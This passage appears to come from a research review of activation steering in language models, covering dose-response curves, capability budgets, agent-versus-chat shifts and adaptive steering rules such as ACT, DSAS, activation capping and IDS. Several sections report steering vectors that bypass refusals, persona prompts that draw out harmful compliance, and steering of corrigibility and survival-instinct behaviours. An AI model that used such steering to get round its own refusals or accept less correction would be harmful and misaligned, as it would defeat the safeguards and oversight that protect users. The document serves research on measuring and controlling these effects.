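Population curves also cannot show whether the prompts that respond are the same ones that break. Bodin and colleagues checked this by running each prompt at every whole-number dose up to 8. Of the Alpaca requests that the unsteered model answered, the steered model gave an intact refusal to 99% at one or more doses with the pooled vector, and to 97% with the WildGuardMix vector. Almost every prompt therefore has a workable dose, even for a vector whose curves overlap, and the difficulty comes from using one dose for all prompts.

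### From an index to a budget

Bodin and colleagues rule out any dose that makes more than 10% of replies degenerate, which is a simple capability budget. On Alpaca, this limit allows dose 6 for the pooled vector, with 99% refusals, but only dose 4 for the WildGuardMix vector, with 56%.

But the budget does not account for sampling error. Nine degenerate replies in 100 could come from a true rate of about 16%. A more cautious rule would require the upper confidence limit to stay below 10%. That would rule out dose 6 for both vectors and make dose 4 the choice, where WildGuardMix is the better of the two. The choice of vector therefore depends on how the rule treats uncertainty.

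*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) uses a proportional budget. For each way of steering OLMo 3 7B, the paper picks the strength that gives the most control while the model keeps at least 80% of its unsteered score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Under this rule, a model that scores 50% unsteered may lose up to 10 percentage points. The paper tests only four strengths, each ten times the last, so a selected strength could be little more than a tenth of the one that would use up the budget.

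### The behaviour-capability frontier

Raj developed the budget into a full procedure that uses separate data for choosing the coefficient and for checking it. Raj steered seven behaviours up and down in Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which makes 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. The behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preference for immediate reward and coordination with other AI systems.

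Raj chose the layer first, scanning all layers at coefficients of −1 and +1, then testing nine layers around the best one with coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. Raj selected the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions. This selection did not take capability into account, so a slightly less effective layer with much less damage could have been rejected.

Next came the coefficient. For each one, Raj measured the change in accuracy on three protected benchmarks, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, with about 1,400 to 1,500 questions each. Resampling the questions 10,000 times gave a 95% lower confidence bound on each change. The coefficient α satisfied a budget ε if

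min over the three benchmarks of LCB(α) ≥ −ε

where LCB is the lower confidence bound. Raj used budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. Suppose the measured changes are −0.5, +0.2 and −1.8 points, with lower bounds of −1.5, −0.9 and −2.9. The coefficient fails the 1-point budget and passes the 3-point budget, in both cases because of the third benchmark. A gain on one test cannot offset a loss on another.

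Among the coefficients that passed, Raj chose the one with the largest effect on the target behaviour. Zero was always an option, so the result could be no steering. Raj then froze the layer and coefficient and tested them on new questions. Raj kept a setting if the lower bound on its target effect was above zero and all three benchmarks again stayed within the budget, and did not retry those that failed.

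| Budget | Combinations with a nonzero coefficient | Survived on new data | Share of nonzero settings | Share of all 56 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The target effect averaged 12.5 percentage points on the validation questions and 12.4 on the new ones. Most failures under the tightest budget, 1 point, came from capability loss. Of the 24 nonzero settings, 23 still had their target effect, but only 9 stayed within the budget on every benchmark. Four of Mistral's 5 nonzero settings still passed at this budget, and none of Llama 2's 3 did. At 3 points, Mistral had the lowest pass rate, 8 of 14, and Qwen2.5 the highest, 12 of 14.

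### Strict budgets partly measure sample size

Raj cautions that low survival under a 1-point budget may reflect wide confidence intervals as well as real damage. Suppose steering changes 5% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, correcting as many as it spoils, so that the true change in accuracy is zero. The standard error of the measured change is √(0.05/1500), about 0.6 percentage points, which puts the lower confidence bound roughly 1 point below the measured value. This harmless coefficient would fail a 1-point budget about half of the time on one benchmark, and more often if it had to pass three. It would almost always pass a 3-point budget.

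The jump in survival between 1 and 3 points is therefore weaker evidence about the models than it seems. The 32 combinations for which the 1-point rule chose zero may include some with a usable coefficient that the tests could not confirm. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many questions.

Choosing the strongest coefficient that passes adds to the problem, because some coefficients near the limit pass by luck. Their measured losses tend to be larger on new questions. This is a good reason to run the second test, though some settings may fail it.

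Bhandari and Wade encountered the same limit with a 3-point margin. They tested whether steering lowers accuracy more in models whose weights have been compressed to 8 or 4 bits, using five samples of 200 GSM8K questions per condition. All six comparisons within single models were inconclusive. The interval for 8-bit compression fit inside the margin only when they pooled three models, which gave a range of −2.6 to +0.7 points.

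### Controls for the direction of the vector

A setting that shifts behaviour and stays within its budget might do so merely because it disturbs the model. To test this, Raj compared the 109 distinct nonzero settings with three kinds of control, using 20 control vectors of each kind per setting:

- Random directions with the same norm as the steering vector, which keep the dose and discard the learned direction.
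- Label-shuffled vectors, which come from the same examples after a random half, on average, of the pairs have had their positive and negative answers swapped.
- Random directions matched to the real vector by KL divergence on prompts about other behaviours.

| Control | Mean effect, range across the four models | Settings where the real vector beat the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
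| Random, same norm | −0.1 to 0.4 points | 105 of 109 |
| Label-shuffled | −1.1 to 0.9 points | 79 of 109 |
| Random, same KL divergence | 0.0 to 1.4 points | 92 of 109 |

The real vectors moved the target by 12.4 points on average, which neither the size of the push nor the amount of disruption explains. The label-shuffled vectors average near zero but beat the real one more often than the other comparison vectors do, probably because they are still built from real differences between answers, and some point partly along the behaviour by chance. With only 20 vectors per comparison, Raj treats the percentile counts as descriptive, not as significance tests.

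The controls show that the target effect, the numerator of the trade-off, comes from the learned direction. They don't show that the accompanying damage is unavoidable, since a better direction might achieve the same effect with less damage.

### Damage outside the protected benchmarks

Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on abilities that had not been used to select them. Perplexity on encyclopedia text rose by 6.6% on average. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 percentage points, more than three times the limit set for the protected benchmarks.

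The GSM8K figure is based on 64 questions, so each question is worth 1.6 points. Only 14 of the 56 settings had a confidence interval that excluded zero. The average is more reliable than any single result, but all 56 settings use the same 64 questions, so a different set might give a different average. In Bhandari and Wade's uncompressed models, steering sentiment to between 30% and 50% of its maximal effect lowered scores by 2 to 5 points, measured on 200 questions per run.

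We should expect a gap between GSM8K and the protected tests, because Raj's steering starts at the beginning of the answer. A multiple-choice letter probably receives the vector once, while a worked solution receives it at every token, and an early mistake can ruin the rest. A budget based on short-answer tests therefore mainly protects short answers.

Open-ended replies exposed a different weakness. Raj had a judge rate answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours on a scale from 0 to 4:

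| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved in both intended directions. Steering towards refusal slightly lowered refusal, and steering away from hallucination raised hallucination as much as steering towards it did. The scores also leave out the worst replies, because Raj removed prompts whose replies never finished, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, before judging. In Llama 3.1, these were 7 of 24 replies steered away from refusal and 5 of 24 steered towards hallucination. An operator would have to count them as failures, even though the dose was within the budget.

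A target effect can transfer to a new topic but be weaker there. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and used them on political questions, and vice versa. In the nine cases with a clear initial effect, the median effect was 46.5% of its original size.

Changing the language can also increase the damage. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set one strength per method on English prompts, then used it on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. With a difference-of-means vector in Gemma-2-2B, the target effect hardly changed, but the loss in relevance to the instruction grew from 0.27 to 0.61 on a two-point scale, and the loss in fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. A strength that meets a budget in English may therefore exceed it in another language, and measuring only the target effect would not reveal this.

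### What each rule requires

To calculate an index, a researcher has to raise the dose well past any that people would use, until half of the model's replies are degenerate. If the sweep ends before that point, the result is only a lower bound. Bodin and colleagues ran their Alpaca test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to dose 8, where the pooled vector produced just 2% degenerate replies. ED50 was about 5.1, so the index is somewhere above 1.57.

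A capability budget requires a list of abilities to protect, a tolerance for each, enough questions to measure losses of that size, and a second set of questions to confirm the choice. It doesn't require information about collapse. A budget is specific to one use, and if the tolerance changes, the operator has to choose the strength again. Someone with the full curves can apply any tolerance, which is a reason to publish whole sweeps and not just the selected setting.

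Bhandari and Wade fix the target effect at a set fraction of its maximum and measure the loss at the dose that achieves it. This suits an operator who needs a minimum effect, such as a certain shift in tone, and wants the vector that achieves it with the least loss. Raj's rule instead limits the loss and accepts whatever effect is available within that limit, so it suits an operator who cannot accept more than a certain loss.

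### Who decides which damage counts

Both rules require a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, which cannot be derived from the data alone. *Controlled Drug Delivery Systems* describes a drug's toxic dose as one whose adverse effects are too frequent or severe for the drug's intended use. So the same side effect can be tolerable in a cancer drug and unacceptable in a headache tablet. According to *Use of Drug Sensitisers to Improve Therapeutic Index in Cancer*, the FDA sets no specific criteria for this judgement and usually weighs benefits against risks case by case for each application.

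In steering research, the experimenter makes this decision, often just by choosing benchmarks. Raj's rule rejects a strength if the score on any protected benchmark drops by more than a tolerance that is the same for all of them, and it ignores everything else. A developer of a mathematics tutor would have to add GSM8K to the protected benchmarks, while someone steering a model that only sorts support tickets could reasonably leave it out.

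Yang and colleagues combine damage differently, rescaling eleven losses to a common range and averaging them with equal weight. The losses cover fluency, knowledge, reasoning, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. They compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. Any activation steering method that had a stronger target effect than their main prompting method also had a larger composite loss. One of the strongest, A-PSR, uses a learned vector and adjusts its strength at each token. In the 9-billion-parameter model, it raised the target score by 1.30 on a two-point scale, with a composite loss of 0.12.

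Very different outcomes can have the same average. A composite of 0.12 could mean a loss of 0.12 on all eleven measures, or a complete loss of one and about 0.03 on each of the others. Raj's minimum rule would detect the second case if that measure were on the protected list. Improvements can also cancel losses, so a vector that makes a model more truthful but less able to reason may appear to do no damage.

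The comparison with prompting covers a range of strengths for each adjustable method, but the A-PSR figures and the language tests use only one strength per method. Yang and colleagues chose the strength with the best harmonic mean of target expression, relevance and fluency. That score leaves out bias, knowledge and safety, although the study also measures them. An operator who adopts a published "best" coefficient also adopts this weighting, usually without seeing it.

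### Larger and proprietary models

Most studies with full sweeps and budgets use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. One of the closest counterparts at a larger scale is *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, which tests capabilities on Llama-3.3-70B. One of its methods, StMP, stayed within about 3 MMLU points of the unsteered model over its whole range of coefficients. Another, StTP, intervenes only on tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a boundary. Using it to make the model more honest lowered MMLU accuracy by 16 points at the coefficient the researchers had selected as best. Many neutral tokens lay on the wrong side of the boundary, so the method altered text that needed no correction. A 5-point MMLU budget would have ruled out that StTP setting but allowed every StMP setting.

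*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) also covers a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and reports severe losses, but it tested only one strength. The paper suggests that this default strength may explain why its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models degraded by different amounts. A reader cannot estimate a therapeutic index from one strength, or tell whether a weaker one would have stayed within a capability budget.

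Steering requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers generally cannot run such sweeps on proprietary models. The models' developers can run them and could publish the target and damage curves without releasing the weights.

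## Why the right strength varies, and methods that adjust it

A strength that stays within a capability budget on average can still be too high for some prompts and too low for others. In the refusal experiments of Bodin and colleagues, almost every prompt had a dose that worked, but that dose varied between prompts. Other vectors push the model away from the target behaviour on some prompts, and a higher dose makes those results worse. The useful range also changes when an operator moves a vector from chat to a tool-using agent. Several methods therefore compute the strength from the model's activations or predictions while it runs.

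### Variation between prompts

The straight line in log-odds separates a wrong dose from a wrong direction. For prompt i,

log(p/(1 − p)) = bᵢ + aᵢα

Prompts with different starting points bᵢ need different doses. If the slope aᵢ is negative, no positive dose helps.

Negative slopes are common. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) computed each vector from 250 training samples and tested it on 500. Steering raised the model's average preference for the matching answer with every style of training prompt, but it lowered that preference on 29% to 43% of the test samples. For the six behaviours that were hardest to steer, it lowered the preference on about half of the samples, and with some prompt styles the average for these behaviours also fell.

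If the individual effects follow a bell curve, those shares imply a standard deviation of 1.8 to 5.7 times the average effect. Bigelow and colleagues' linear account uses the same slope for every prompt, so it can describe averages well and still be wrong about many individual prompts.

In a study of 36 multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat, Braun found two properties of the training examples that predict how reliable a steering vector will be. The first is directional agreement, or how closely the activation differences of the individual training pairs point the same way. If the average cosine between pairs of differences is c, then for a large training set the average cosine between one difference and the steering vector, which is the mean of all the differences, is about √c, ignoring variation in length. A typical example therefore has a cosine of 0.71 with the steering vector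 when c = 0.5, but only 0.32 when c = 0.1, where some examples may even point away from the vector.

The second property is how well the vector separates positive from negative examples. The discriminability index d′ measures this as the distance between the two group means along the vector, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For bell-shaped data, a cutoff halfway between the means misclassifies about 7% of examples at d′ = 3 and 31% at d′ = 1.

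An operator can compute both numbers before steering anything. Changing the training prompts is a less promising remedy. Braun compared seven prompt styles and found that their vectors had different directions but performed similarly. A behaviour that was hard to steer with one style tended to be hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple to represent the behaviour.

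*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examines prompts on which the steered model's top prediction was still not the target. In 30% to 90% of these failures, depending on the family of tests, the unsteered activation pointed away from the steering direction, which the paper interprets as a sign that the model does not encode the concept for that prompt. Another 10% to 27% had high perturbation sensitivity, which across layers was associated with almost no steering effect. A further 10% to 35% looked just like successes, except that the correct token ranked second to fifth, and these are the best candidates for a slightly higher dose.

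### From chat to tool-using agents

Most researchers choose a coefficient using single-turn chat prompts, but an agent's prompt also contains tool descriptions, format instructions and the results of earlier steps. The resulting change in steering can be summarised as a gain, T, which is the steering effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat at the same dose. Pinto shows that one cannot tell from this ratio whether potency or efficacy has changed.

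Suppose the chat curve has an EC50 of 10 and a Hill slope of 4. If the agent curve has the same ceiling but an EC50 of 6, the vector is more potent in the agent setting. If the EC50 stays at 10 and the ceiling is 77% higher, the vector is more effective there.

| Dose | T if only potency changes | T if only efficacy changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.77 |

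An experimenter who tests only dose 10 gets the same result in both scenarios, and so can't tell whether a lower dose would correct the change, as in the first, or only weaken the vector's effect, as in the second.

Pinto swept the dose in both settings, with an agent that alternates between written reasoning and calls to dummy tools. Some vectors induced the target behaviour and others bypassed refusals. In all five sweeps that Pinto scored this way, T was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. For Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11, and for the inducing vector in Qwen2.5-7B from 10.05 down to 0.84. Whether steering appears amplified in agents therefore depends on the dose tested.

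Fitting a four-parameter logistic to each whole curve gives a more stable comparison, the shift in EC50:

| Model and vector | EC50 in chat | EC50 in agent | Shift (95% interval) | Agent dose as a share of chat dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.84 | 5.85 | +1.0 (0.8 to 1.3) | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | −0.2 (−1.3 to 0.8) | 99% |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | −5.5 (−7.9 to −3.2) | 69% |
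| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | −12.4 (−13.7 to −10.9) | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B, induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | −886 (−945 to −806) | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | −10.9 (−15.8 to −4.6) | 36% |

The raw shifts are in each model's own units, so only their signs and the last column are comparable. Gemma's shift of −886 and the shift of −12.4 for the inducing vector in Qwen2.5-7B both mean that the agent reaches half the effect at just over 60% of the chat dose. With the bypass vector in Qwen2.5-7B, the chat EC50 is nearly three times the agent EC50. Llama needs a dose about a fifth higher in the agent than in chat.

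The two curves differ by more than a shift. If they differed only by a shift and had equal ceilings, T would stay on one side of 1. In three of the five sweeps, the shift at 75% of the response also differed clearly from the shift at 25%. The sign of the shift is therefore more certain than its size.

Only Llama provides evidence of a positive shift, and that shift was no longer statistically significant when Pinto excluded doses too high to give trustworthy readings (+1.35, interval −0.03 to 1.59). Positive shifts were also harder to detect than negative ones, because a large positive shift pushes the agent's midpoint towards doses at which the text breaks down. One positive result among these models therefore does not reliably show how common positive shifts are. The OLMo estimate also has a weakness, because Pinto discarded incoherent replies before fitting, which at one dose left only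 eight prompts with usable replies in both settings.

The table omits the inducing vector for OLMo-2-7B, which Pinto excluded because the outputs collapsed. Its fitted shift was +20.4, but comparing the doses at which the measured responses crossed 50% gave −3.6. Pinto also excluded a vector for Starling-7B that failed the same validity check.

### Why the shift is hard to predict

A change in relative dose does not, on its own, explain most of the differences in EC50 between chat and agent prompts. Activations were 9% to 14% smaller in the agent prompts, so the same coefficient was a larger relative dose. That would make the agent EC50 roughly 10% lower than the chat EC50 in every model, but most of the measured shifts were much larger, and Llama's EC50 was higher in the agent prompts.

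A second explanation is that the unsteered activation already points further along the vector in one setting than in the other. Combined with the difference in size, this predicted that Llama would need about 60% of the chat dose in the agent, but it needed 121%. Pinto also found that one unit of coefficient moved Llama's final activations 19% further in the agent than in chat, which again should have made the vector more potent in the agent.

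Another possibility is that a vector built from chat examples works poorly for agents. Pinto built new vectors from agent prompts for one model. The shift kept its sign in all 20 valid comparisons and grew for the inducing vector.

Pinto's forecast perfectly ranked the shifts of the first four models, and then of five. Before running the sweep on Gemma-3-12B, Pinto registered the prediction that its shift would be positive and, after normalisation, the largest of the six, but it was clearly negative. A random ranking of five models has a 1 in 120 chance of being perfect, so the forecast's earlier record was weaker support than it looked. A published measure of where steering succeeds within one setting did even worse at forecasting the shift between settings, with a squared error 313 times that of guessing the average. For now, an operator has to repeat the sweep in the setting where the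 model will run.

Pinto planned an experiment to edit the agent's format instructions but not the task, then cancelled it after a preliminary check failed. The study therefore shows that the setting changes the dose, but not which part of the setting is responsible.

### Rules based on a classifier

A steering rule can adjust its strength at every token by replacing the fixed coefficient with a function of the model's current state, much as doctors adjust a patient's warfarin dose according to regular clotting tests.

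Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, wanted to make models more truthful. Their method, ACT, acts on attention heads, the parallel units within an attention module. For each head, they trained a probe on truthful and untruthful answers. It converts the head's activation into a score p between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the activation resembles those from truthful answers. The strength is then

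α = A(1 − p + β)

with constants A and β. *One Token Can Be Enough* uses A = 12 and β = 0, after the original. A score of 0.9 then gives a coefficient of 1.2, and a score of 0.2 gives 9.6.

ACT also sorts its training questions into clusters and builds a separate vector and probe for each, on the theory that different kinds of falsehood need different corrections. Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions:

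| LLaMA-7B with | Combined score for truth and informativeness |
|---|---|
| No steering | 23.1% |
| One vector, fixed strength | 27.6% |
| One vector, adaptive strength | 29.7% |
| Several vectors, fixed strength | 40.4% |
| Several vectors, adaptive strength | 42.3% |

Adaptive strength added about two percentage points in each case, while the additional vectors added almost 13. Most of ACT's advantage therefore came from choosing a better direction rather than from adjusting the strength. The automatic judge also overstated the benefit. It rated 24% of the unsteered answers and 58% of the steered ones as true, whereas human raters judged 23% and 48% to be true.

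Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering, or DSAS, makes a stronger case for varying the dose. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, separate the decision of when to steer from the choice of method. At each steered layer, a logistic classifier g estimates how much a token's activation h resembles unwanted text. The new activation is a mixture of the original and whatever the steering method T would produce:

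h′ = (1 − g(h)) · h + g(h) · T(h)

For ordinary steering, where T(h) = h + λv, this simplifies to h′ = h + g(h)λv. A token with g = 0.02 gets 2% of the full dose λ, and one with g = 0.95 gets 95%.

In the toxicity experiments, each classifier learned from only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. To avoid fitting noise, the researchers first reduced every activation to its five main components. They then swept λ and reported the setting with the least toxic output among those that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered MMLU by at most 3%. With difference-of-means vectors, the toxicity scores were:

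| Model | Unsteered | Fixed strength | With DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

DSAS improved the result within the same capability budget because it allowed a larger λ. It applied little steering to harmless text, so perplexity and MMLU scores worsened less. In an illustration that used bananas as a stand-in for toxic content, fixed steering at λ = 1 turned a fairy-tale opening about an old man in a forest into text about computer code. With DSAS, the model continued the story even at λ = 2.

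However, the budget doesn't account for the quality of replies to toxic prompts, which receive nearly the full dose. The researchers measured perplexity on Wikipedia sentences and knowledge on MMLU, where the classifier's output should mostly stay near zero. DSAS limits where the damage occurs, but someone still has to choose λ for the text that triggers steering.

### Rules based on a limit

Activation capping sets a minimum for an activation's position along a direction. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a direction they call the assistant axis, which they built by having models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. It is the model's mean activation in its default role minus its mean activation when fully in other roles. Activations drifted away from the assistant end in long conversations about the model's own consciousness or a user's emotional distress,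 but hardly moved during coding help.

With the axis v scaled to a norm of 1, the rule is

h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·v) · v

where h·v is the activation's position along the axis and τ is the minimum. If τ is 10, a token at 7 gets a push of 3 and a token at 12 gets none. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in 912,000 recorded responses, which included both default and role-playing behaviour. Capping a single layer was not enough, so they capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

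Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. Without intervention, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, they chose the layers and the minimum based on results from these same tests, then checked the chosen setting in four example conversations. They did not confirm the results on a second set of questions, as Raj's procedure requires.

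The minimum was also close to the average position of ordinary assistant responses. If those positions are roughly symmetric, about half of normal responses would average below it. Capping probably preserved ability because it moved most normal tokens only slightly, not because it left them unchanged.

In-Distribution Steering, or IDS, limits the dose from above. It uses the strongest push that keeps the activation within the range the model produces when it shows the target behaviour naturally. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, compute it in four steps:

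1. They collect activations at the last token of prompts on which the model does and does not show the behaviour, and take the difference of means as the steering vector.
2. They reduce the activations to the main components that together explain 40% of the variation.
3. They measure how far each positive example lies from the centre of the positive group, using the Mahalanobis distance, which counts distance in standard deviations and so allows more movement in directions where the group is spread out. The limit ε is the distance that 95% of the examples fall within.
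4. At each token and layer, they solve a quadratic equation for the largest α that keeps the steered activation within ε. If no α does, they use the one that brings the activation closest to the centre.

Suppose, in one dimension, that the positive group has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the limit is 2 standard deviations, and one unit of α moves the activation by 3. The upper edge is then 14. A token at 4 gets α = 3.3 and a token at 9 gets 1.7. A token exactly at the centre still gets 1.3, because the rule moves each activation to the upper edge. Unlike ACT, DSAS and capping, IDS gives a substantial dose to activations that already resemble those of the positive group.

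The tests covered six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Averaged over the models, IDS corrected a net 55% of the written answers that lacked the target behaviour, while fixed steering corrected 32% at a strength of 1 and 27% at 1.5. Average perplexity was 4.7 for IDS, 4.3 for fixed steering at a strength of 1 and 4.6 at 1.5.

The comparison tested only two fixed strengths, so it cannot show whether IDS beats a well-chosen fixed dose. In Gemma-2-2B, the average IDS dose was 1.5 to 4 times that of fixed steering at a strength of 1. The doses were closest on the refusal prompts, where the two methods corrected 92% and 93% of replies and fixed steering had lower perplexity. Fixed steering at a strength of 1.5, which was about the average IDS dose on those prompts, corrected only 69%. IDS reached a good result without a search, but a search could have found an equally good fixed dose.

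Steering within the limit sometimes made the model less accurate. When Vogels and colleagues steered Qwen-2.5-7B towards correct answers on MMLU, IDS reduced the number of correct answers by 49%, while fixed steering slightly increased it. The limit leaves out 60% of the variation in the activations, so a push can stay within the normal range for the main components and still disrupt something else. IDS also derives the limit from the last tokens of prompts but applies it to every generated token.

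### A rule based on the change in predictions

An older method measures the effect of steering directly. In 2024, most steering papers used one coefficient for the whole reply. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, instead ask before each token how much strong steering would change the prediction:

1. Run the model without steering to get the next-token distribution p.
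2. Run it with a coefficient of 2 to get the distribution q.
3. Keep only the most probable tokens from each distribution and rescale the probabilities over the combined set.
4. Set α to KL(p‖q), or to 2 if the divergence is larger.

For example, a model being steered towards Italian might have only two candidate tokens, one English and one Italian. Before the first word, the English token has a probability of 90% without steering and 10% with strong steering. The divergence is 1.76, so α is set to that value. After several Italian words, the English token has a probability of 5% without steering and 1% with strong steering. The divergence is now 0.04, so steering almost stops.

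Scalena and colleagues tested the rule on Mistral 7B Instruct by steering the language of the reply together with either informality or unsafe content. In most cases the rule gave the best balance between the target properties and fluency. The coefficient usually fell sharply after the first few tokens, but it can rise again if the text starts to drift. This could have helped in one example where only the first token was steered. The model answered an English question with "Due", the Italian for "two", and then continued in English with "Due to the arid climate".

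The rule applies a higher dose when the vector changes the next-token prediction more, whether or not the change is useful. If a coefficient of 2 would turn the next token into nonsense, the divergence is large and the rule steers strongly. If the vector has little effect on the model, the divergence is small and the rule applies almost no steering, even when the behaviour is absent. The rule also uses the divergence directly as a coefficient, which works only if the vector has a suitable length. Scalena and colleagues tested only one model. In later experiments on OLMo 3 7B, neither this rule nor ACT's consistently beat steering a short prefix at fixed strength.

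### The costs of adjusting strength

Rules that use only the current activation add little computation. ACT raised the time for a TruthfulQA run from 18.2 to 18.5 minutes. With activations of 4,096 numbers, DSAS needs about 8,200 arithmetic operations per token at each steered layer, which is negligible compared with the layer's own computation. Dynamic Activation Composition needs more computation because it requires one run without steering, one at full strength for each property, and usually another at the chosen strength.

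Measurement errors matter more. Suppose 1% of tokens are toxic, and a classifier catches all of them but also flags 5% of the others. About five out of every six flagged tokens needed no steering. When the DSAS classifier cannot separate the two kinds of text, its output stays near 0.5, and the method becomes fixed steering at half strength. This failure is mild, but the operator loses the selectivity that justified the larger λ. ACT has an additional problem because it uses the probe's weights as the steering vector by default. Each push raises the probe's score whether or not the answer becomes more truthful, so the score isn't independent evidence that steering worked.

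A rule for adjusting strength also depends on the conditions it was tuned under. Vogels and colleagues compared IDS with an earlier adaptive method, MERA, which uses the same formula as activation capping but a different direction and minimum. They set MERA's minimum on a dataset of spam text messages and used it for other behaviours, although the same minimum can have a different effect with a vector of a different scale. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote replies to the refusal prompts under MERA, none showed the target behaviour, and perplexity reached 27.5, compared with 5.4 under IDS. Vogels and colleagues attribute such collapses to excessive strength. Strength alone does not explain them, since in Gemma-2-2B the same average coefficient accompanied nonsense on refusal prompts but did no harm on another behaviour.

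Changing the language causes a similar mismatch. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the assistant axis of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. The English default state lay above the minimum set with English data, so capping would leave it unchanged, but the default states in the other 30 languages all lay below that minimum. A cap that corrects unusual behaviour in English would therefore steer ordinary replies in the other 30, most strongly in languages with little training text. Yoo and colleagues did not test whether this harms the replies. It might even help, since models tend to be less safe in those languages, but the operator would be steering continuously without having chosen to.

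The direction of the axis also varied between languages. Its cosine with the English axis was 0.91 for Spanish and 0.38 for Swahili. These differences affected behaviour less than would be expected from the cosines. In nine languages, steering away from the assistant with a language's own axis produced harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than steering with the English axis.

Pinto's measurements suggest that rules tuned in chat could also fail in agents, although nobody has tested the rules described here in both settings. In Llama-3.1-8B, the unsteered activation at the end of the prompt had a cosine of −0.33 with the steering vector in chat and −0.18 in the agent. A rule that fills the gap up to a fixed minimum would give a lower dose in the agent because the gap is smaller there, but according to the fitted curves, Llama needed a higher dose in the agent than in chat.

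## When to start and stop steering

Besides setting the strength, the operator has to choose which tokens to steer. Steering every prompt token changes the activations that represent the question. Steering only the last prompt token changes the activations at the position where the model predicts the first token of its reply. Prefix steering covers the last prompt token and the first few generated tokens. Contrastive Activation Addition steers every generated token, and some newer methods steer when particular tokens, such as paragraph breaks, appear later in the reply.

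This choice can change the usable strength more than tenfold. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* used difference-of-means vectors for 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama 2 7B Chat. For each set of positions, the researchers looked for the smallest coefficient at which most outputs began to turn into nonsense:

| Steered positions | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
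| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All prompt and generated tokens | 3 | 3 |

Gemma breaks down at a coefficient of 50 when only the last prompt token is steered, but at 5 when the whole prompt is steered. A coefficient of 10 is a fifth of the first limit and twice the second, so an operator can't choose a strength before choosing which positions to steer.

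The number of steered tokens does not explain the pattern, and doses at different tokens do not simply add up. Steering every token of a reply, up to 32 tokens, had the same limit as steering one prompt token. Steering the whole prompt lowered the limit by a factor of 10 in Gemma and 16 in Llama 2, probably because the model attends to the question through the keys and values of those tokens. Steering only the generated tokens leaves the question intact in the key-value cache.

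These limits are rough. The researchers used them to set the top of their sweeps, and the 32-token cap leaves little time for damage to build up. In longer replies, the limit for steering every generated token would probably be lower than the limit for steering a single prompt token.

### Prefixes of one and five tokens

*One Token Can Be Enough* tests whether steering can stop almost as soon as the reply begins. If t = 0 is the last prompt token and k is the length of the prefix, the coefficient is

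α(t) = α₀ for t = 0, …, k − 1, and 0 afterwards

A one-token prefix therefore touches only the prompt, while a five-token prefix also covers the first four generated tokens.

The tests covered Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. Three of the five tasks concerned the content or tone of the reply: responding harmlessly to the harmful requests in HarmBench, writing with positive sentiment, and being polite. The other two concerned the format of the final answer to the mathematics problems in MATH-500. The researchers measured capability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro for the first three tasks and on the MATH-500 problems for the other two.

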